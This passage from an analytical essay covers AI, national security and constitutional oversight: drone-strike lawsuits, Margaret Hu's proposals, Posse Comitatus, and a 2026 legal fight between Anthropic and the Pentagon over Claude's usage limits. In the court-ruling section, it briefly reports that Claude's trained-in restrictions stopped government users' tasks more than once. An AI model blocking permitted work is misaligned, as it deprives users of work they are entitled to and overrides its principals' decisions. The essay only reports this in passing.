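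Kareem based his claim on five explosions he had narrowly escaped in the summer of 2016. In one, a Hellfire missile destroyed a vehicle belonging to his team while he sat in another nearby. Collyer let his constitutional claims go ahead in 2018 because he was asking for a chance to be heard before the government killed him, not asking her to second-guess a strike. During settlement talks, the government offered to read a written statement from him. He refused and asked to see the information it already had so that he could rebut it.

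The government then invoked the state secrets privilege. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2019), Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, holding that the privilege is absolute once the government properly asserts it, even against a claim about the right to life. She acknowledged that if the government prosecuted Kareem, it would have to disclose any classified information material to his defense or drop the charges. A citizen on trial for terrorism can therefore learn more about the evidence against him than a citizen who believes his government is trying to kill him without a trial.

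At the appeal hearing, according to FindLaw, Judge Patricia Millett called the government's position "extraordinary," but the appeals court never ruled on it. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Judge Karen Henderson (2021) wrote for all three judges that Kareem had no standing. Syria, Russia, Iran, Turkey and several armed groups were all involved in the fighting, and his complaint did not plausibly show that the strikes were American or aimed at him. The court also threw out the 2019 ruling, which leaves open whether state secrets can defeat a claim like his.

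The decision is hard to fault on those facts, because Aleppo and Idlib were battlefields. But under it, anyone in Kareem's position needs evidence that the government has targeted them before a court will hear their case, and the government holds that evidence and classifies it.

### Foreigners abroad

Most of the people whom metadata might mark for a strike are not Americans and have less constitutional protection. Foreigners outside the United States who have no substantial connection to the country generally cannot claim rights under the Due Process Clause.

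In August 2012 Salem bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni imam, preached a sermon challenging al-Qaeda to justify its attacks on civilians. A few days later, three strangers came looking for him. He was afraid of them, so he brought a relative, Waleed, who was one of the village's two policemen. As the men talked, four missiles killed all five. The family alleged that this was an American "signature strike", an attack on people whose names the government does not know but whose metadata suggests suspicious behavior. A Yemeni security official later offered a relative $100,000 and said it came from the US government, but retracted the statement when the relative asked for it in writing.

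The family sued under international law and a statute on torture and unlawful killing. They argued that the strangers could have been arrested at a checkpoint, or attacked earlier while they were alone. In *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2017) held that courts cannot decide whether a strike on a foreign target was mistaken or unjustified. She relied on the ruling against the owners of the El-Shifa factory. The court therefore never considered whether metadata had played any part. Brown, a conservative appointed by George W. Bush, also wrote a separate opinion about who was left to restrain the drone program. According to E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, she called congressional oversight of it a "joke".

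## How does AI shift power within government, and what oversight does Hu want?

Hu thinks AI widens the kind of oversight gap Judge Brown complained about, because an agency can change how it treats people by changing its software, without asking Congress or the courts.

If 100,000 travelers arrive each day and 1 percent exceed the hypothetical border score's cutoff of 80, officers question 1,000 people. Lowering the cutoff to 70, which 3 percent exceed, raises that number to 3,000. A statute with the same effect would need votes in both houses of Congress, and a formal regulation would normally need public notice and comment. Changing the cutoff requires neither, and the extra 2,000 travelers have no published rule to challenge. This seems to be what Hu meant by calling AI a "shortcut to governance".

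Some of that power goes to the executive branch, which runs the agencies, and some to the companies that build the systems. William & Mary Law School's *Professor Margaret Hu Joins the Washington Signal Lunch Hour Podcast* reports that Hu considers this privatization of government power the deepest structural danger.

Governments have always used contractors, so Hu's claim depends on AI contractors having a new kind of influence. A company that trains a threat model partly decides what counts as a threat, whereas a company that builds a fighter jet doesn't decide whom to bomb. But the agency is still responsible for how it uses the model's score, so a contractor's involvement does not by itself prevent a court from reviewing the decision.

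### The constitutional quadrilateral

Hu extends Jack Balkin's description of online free speech as a triangle of governments, technology companies and speakers. A government can, for example, press a company to delete a post without any official dealing with the speaker. Hu adds AI systems as a fourth corner and calls the result a "constitutional quadrilateral". If the traveler complains about her border score, the agency might tell her that the software flagged her and the company might tell her that the agency picked the cutoff, and she can't cross-examine the model.

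AI probably doesn't deserve its own corner of the quadrilateral, because a model has no legal duties and somebody always owns or operates it. Treating it as a separate party could help the agency and the company avoid blame. Hu presumably doesn't want that, since the notes for *Preventing Constitutional Competition*, an episode of Fordham Law School's podcast Bite-Sized Business Law, list her skepticism about anthropomorphizing AI. The quadrilateral helps show where a right can be lost, but a judge could not use it to decide who is liable.

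On the Washington Signal podcast, Hu also suggested a "separation of AI church and state" to stop any single institution from gathering too much power. The law school's summary does not specify a rule for this. One version might bar the same company from supplying the data, building the model and running the program for the agency.

Hu says in her testimony that AI could erode the separation of powers, but she does not develop this into a doctrine. Her detailed constitutional arguments are about due process and equal protection.

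### Military tools at home

Her most concrete structural argument is about the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally forbids using the military to enforce domestic law. In *Biometric Cyberintelligence and the Posse Comitatus Act*, Hu (2017) argues that the Act will be hard to enforce when the military contributes data instead of soldiers.

The military collects fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of faces, which analysts combine with other intelligence to identify people. As agencies link their databases, civilian police can benefit from this work without soldiers being deployed on American streets. A defendant may not find out that the police used it. Hu discusses "parallel construction", in which investigators who received a secret tip obtain the evidence again by another route and show the court only the second version.

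One case she covers, *United States v. Dreyer*, shows that the limits on military involvement in civilian policing can apply to software, and that breaking them may have few consequences. A Navy investigator searched file-sharing traffic across all of Washington state for child abuse images and found a civilian, Michael Dreyer. In 2015 an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the search violated those limits but still let prosecutors use the evidence.

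According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), compliance with the Act usually depends on "military self-restraint". Another federal law lets the military give the police information it collects during normal operations. The Act also doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. Lawfare has raised the possibility that governors could activate Guard cyber units, perhaps under White House pressure, to monitor networks used by immigrant smugglers.

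Hu wants the Act reinforced. The Act is a better basis for a structural rule than the quadrilateral, because Congress has already separated the roles of soldiers and police and could extend that separation to data.

### Deeks, Rozenshtein and Knowles

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls an opaque AI system inside a secret government program a "double black box". In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book, she examines the officials who are supposed to keep such programs lawful. A government lawyer reviewing a raid can ask an analyst why he thinks it is the right house. If a model picked the house, the lawyer may be unable to learn what data trained it or whether the government obtained that data legally. Deeks expects influence to pass from lawyers and policymakers to engineers. She also notes that the Freedom of Information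 Act, which lets the public request government records, does not apply to contractors.

Hu mostly writes about people outside the government who can't see what happens inside it. Deeks shows that the people inside may not know much more. She notes that, even without AI, intelligence officials misunderstood how some National Security Agency surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that oversees such surveillance.

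Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, worries more about the White House than about companies. Presidents have never been able to supervise nearly three million federal employees. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) suggests that a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against that president's wishes. He reports that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Sorting replies falls far short of controlling every decision, but the same kind of tool could search other work messages for dissent.

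He also describes "perfect enforcement". Congress wrote harsh penalties assuming that officials would ignore most minor violations. If software catches every visa overstay, the same statute becomes much harsher without a vote. This extends Hu's argument about cost from individual rights to the powers of Congress.

Several Supreme Court justices want to revive the nondelegation doctrine but exempt national security. Justice Neil Gorsuch defends the exemption by arguing that the president already has his own constitutional powers in foreign affairs, so Congress gives away no legislative power. In *Delegating National Security* (2021), Robert Knowles of the University of Baltimore answers that the meaning of "national security" keeps expanding and the exemption could leave little of the doctrine in force. He also thinks no president can really supervise the security agencies and their contractors.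 According to a 2011 book he cites, 1,074 government organizations and nearly 2,000 companies worked in counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence.

Knowles and Rozenshtein disagree about presidential control, or at least describe different periods. The usual defense of broad delegation is that an elected president answers for the agencies. That defense gets stronger if AI gives the president the control that Knowles says presidents lack, but the president would also face less resistance from officials who might have refused a bad order.

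Hu could not easily win in court by relying on either scholar's work. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a nondelegation challenge and held that an agency may rely on a private corporation's help if the agency retains final decision-making authority. A border agency that formally adopts a contractor's scores would probably meet that standard.

### The case for executive discretion

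Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a single executive can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Responding to cyberattacks can require these qualities. Rozenshtein imagines an American system that detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid and disrupts the attacker's military networks within three minutes. That is too little time to consult Congress, and publishing the system's rules would help the next attacker avoid it. The president will also get the blame if the grid fails, which is a reason to let him choose the defenses.

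Rozenshtein does not oppose AI in government, and he notes that it might treat identical cases more consistently and accurately than millions of officials do.

These are good arguments against requiring approval in the middle of an attack, but much weaker ones against rules that Congress sets beforehand. In Rozenshtein's scenario, the system relies on authority that officials delegated in advance. Congress could limit that authority in advance too, and keep the details classified.

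### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the company's attempt to set limits itself. In fall 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", a view close to Hu's.

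On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to force it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, saying that the commander in chief decides how the military fights. The Pentagon then designated the company a risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

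Anthropic won most of the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. She rejected a separate claim based on the separation of powers. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The trade site MeriTalk reports that Lin's ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

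The D.C. Circuit let the other designation stand in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way overseas. Katsas found the process fair because the Pentagon promptly told the company its reasons and let it respond. Judge Henderson, who had written the opinion against Kareem, dissented.

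On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling stops it from banning contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

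Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Neither decided whether the military may use AI for those purposes.

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Harvard law student Gantt (2026) agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but objects to a company setting them. He argues that a new chief executive could drop them and that the company probably can't check what happens on classified systems. Lin's opinion supports him on the second point. It describes the limits in the Pentagon's version as purely contractual, and Anthropic as unable to see directly how the military used Claude. Gantt adds that Congress would have felt less pressure to act if the Pentagon had quietly accepted the terms. That may be true, but a weak private limit could be better than none while Congress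 debates the issue.

In practice, the president currently sets most of the limits. "All lawful uses" is only as strict as the statutes, though it sounds like deference to Congress. The Congressional Research Service reported in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models. Congress had only required reports on autonomous weapons, including notice within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09.

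Congress has a strong constitutional claim to do more. It controls military spending and can make rules for the armed forces. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown* (1952), and Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress. In practice, though, a president can veto a bill that restricts him.

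Hu discussed the dispute on Fordham's Bite-Sized Business Law podcast. The episode notes connect it to military contracts and power and mention the risk of letting national security override checks and balances, but they don't attribute to her any view on who should set the limits. Judging by her other work, her principles seem to favor Congress, since she distrusts both private government and an unchecked executive.

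### What Hu would change

Hu often leaves open who would carry out her proposals, so the middle column below gives the likeliest candidates.

| Proposal | Who would act | What it would check |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-based AI law | Congress and state legislatures | Automated decisions that affect constitutional rights |
| Stronger Posse Comitatus Act | Congress | Military data and tools in domestic policing |
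| Federal data privacy infrastructure | Congress and a public data company | Who holds personal data and how they use it |
| AI Bill of Rights | Congress or the White House | Unfair or unexplained automated decisions |
| Safeguards for police AI | Illinois lawmakers and police | Bias and opacity in police tools |

Only the Posse Comitatus proposal is aimed directly at a national security agency. Even a stronger Posse Comitatus Act would cover only the military, not civilian agencies such as the CIA, unless Congress widened it.

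A rights-based AI law would start with people's rights, such as equal treatment and a chance to contest a decision, and base its requirements for AI systems on them. Whether it applied to security agencies would depend on its wording. The European Union's AI Act, which Hu discussed on the Fordham podcast, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An American law with the same exclusion would fail to address much of what concerns her.

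The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, called for notice, an explanation and access to a human alternative. These would have helped the traveler with the unexplained border score, but the Blueprint was not binding, and it accepted that police might have to limit notice to protect sensitive information. Hu published her article *Biometrics and an AI Bill of Rights* the same year. She cites it in her testimony among her work on whether people can still claim equality and due process when digital systems stand between them and the government.

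The data proposal is the most technically detailed. In *National Security and Federalizing Data Privacy Infrastructure for AI Governance* (2024), Hu, Behar and Ottenheimer describe how Flanders, in Belgium, is giving its 6.5 million citizens personal "data vaults". A shop or agency asks for access instead of keeping its own copy of the data. The owner can see who looked at what, and can withdraw consent. A public company, Athumi, oversees the system, and the law forbids it to profile people.

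The essay presents this mainly as a defense against foreign governments that buy, steal or scrape Americans' data. A classified US program probably wouldn't show up in a citizen's access log, but the vaults could still restrain American agencies indirectly by leaving less data for brokers to sell them. The proposal warrants caution because Ottenheimer works for Inrupt, whose technology the essay recommends, and because a national system for everyone's records is hard to reconcile with Hu's fear of universal databases unless the law firmly stops the government from opening the vaults.

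On 21 July 2026, Hu testified to the Illinois advisory committee of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which had been studying police use of AI since February. According to William & Mary Law School's *Professor Margaret Hu Serves as Expert Witness on AI in Law Enforcement*, she pointed the committee to the state and federal constitutions, Illinois's biometric privacy law, and standards from the European Union and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committee can only recommend changes. The biometric law exempts state and local agencies and their contractors, and NIST's AI framework is voluntary. Of the items on her list, only the constitutions already bind the police, and only the federal one binds national security agencies.

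Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and the clearance to examine secret systems. This office would reach classified programs more directly, though he warns that the agencies could capture it. Its staff could at least test the border score or a targeting model without first having to prove in court that it had harmed them.
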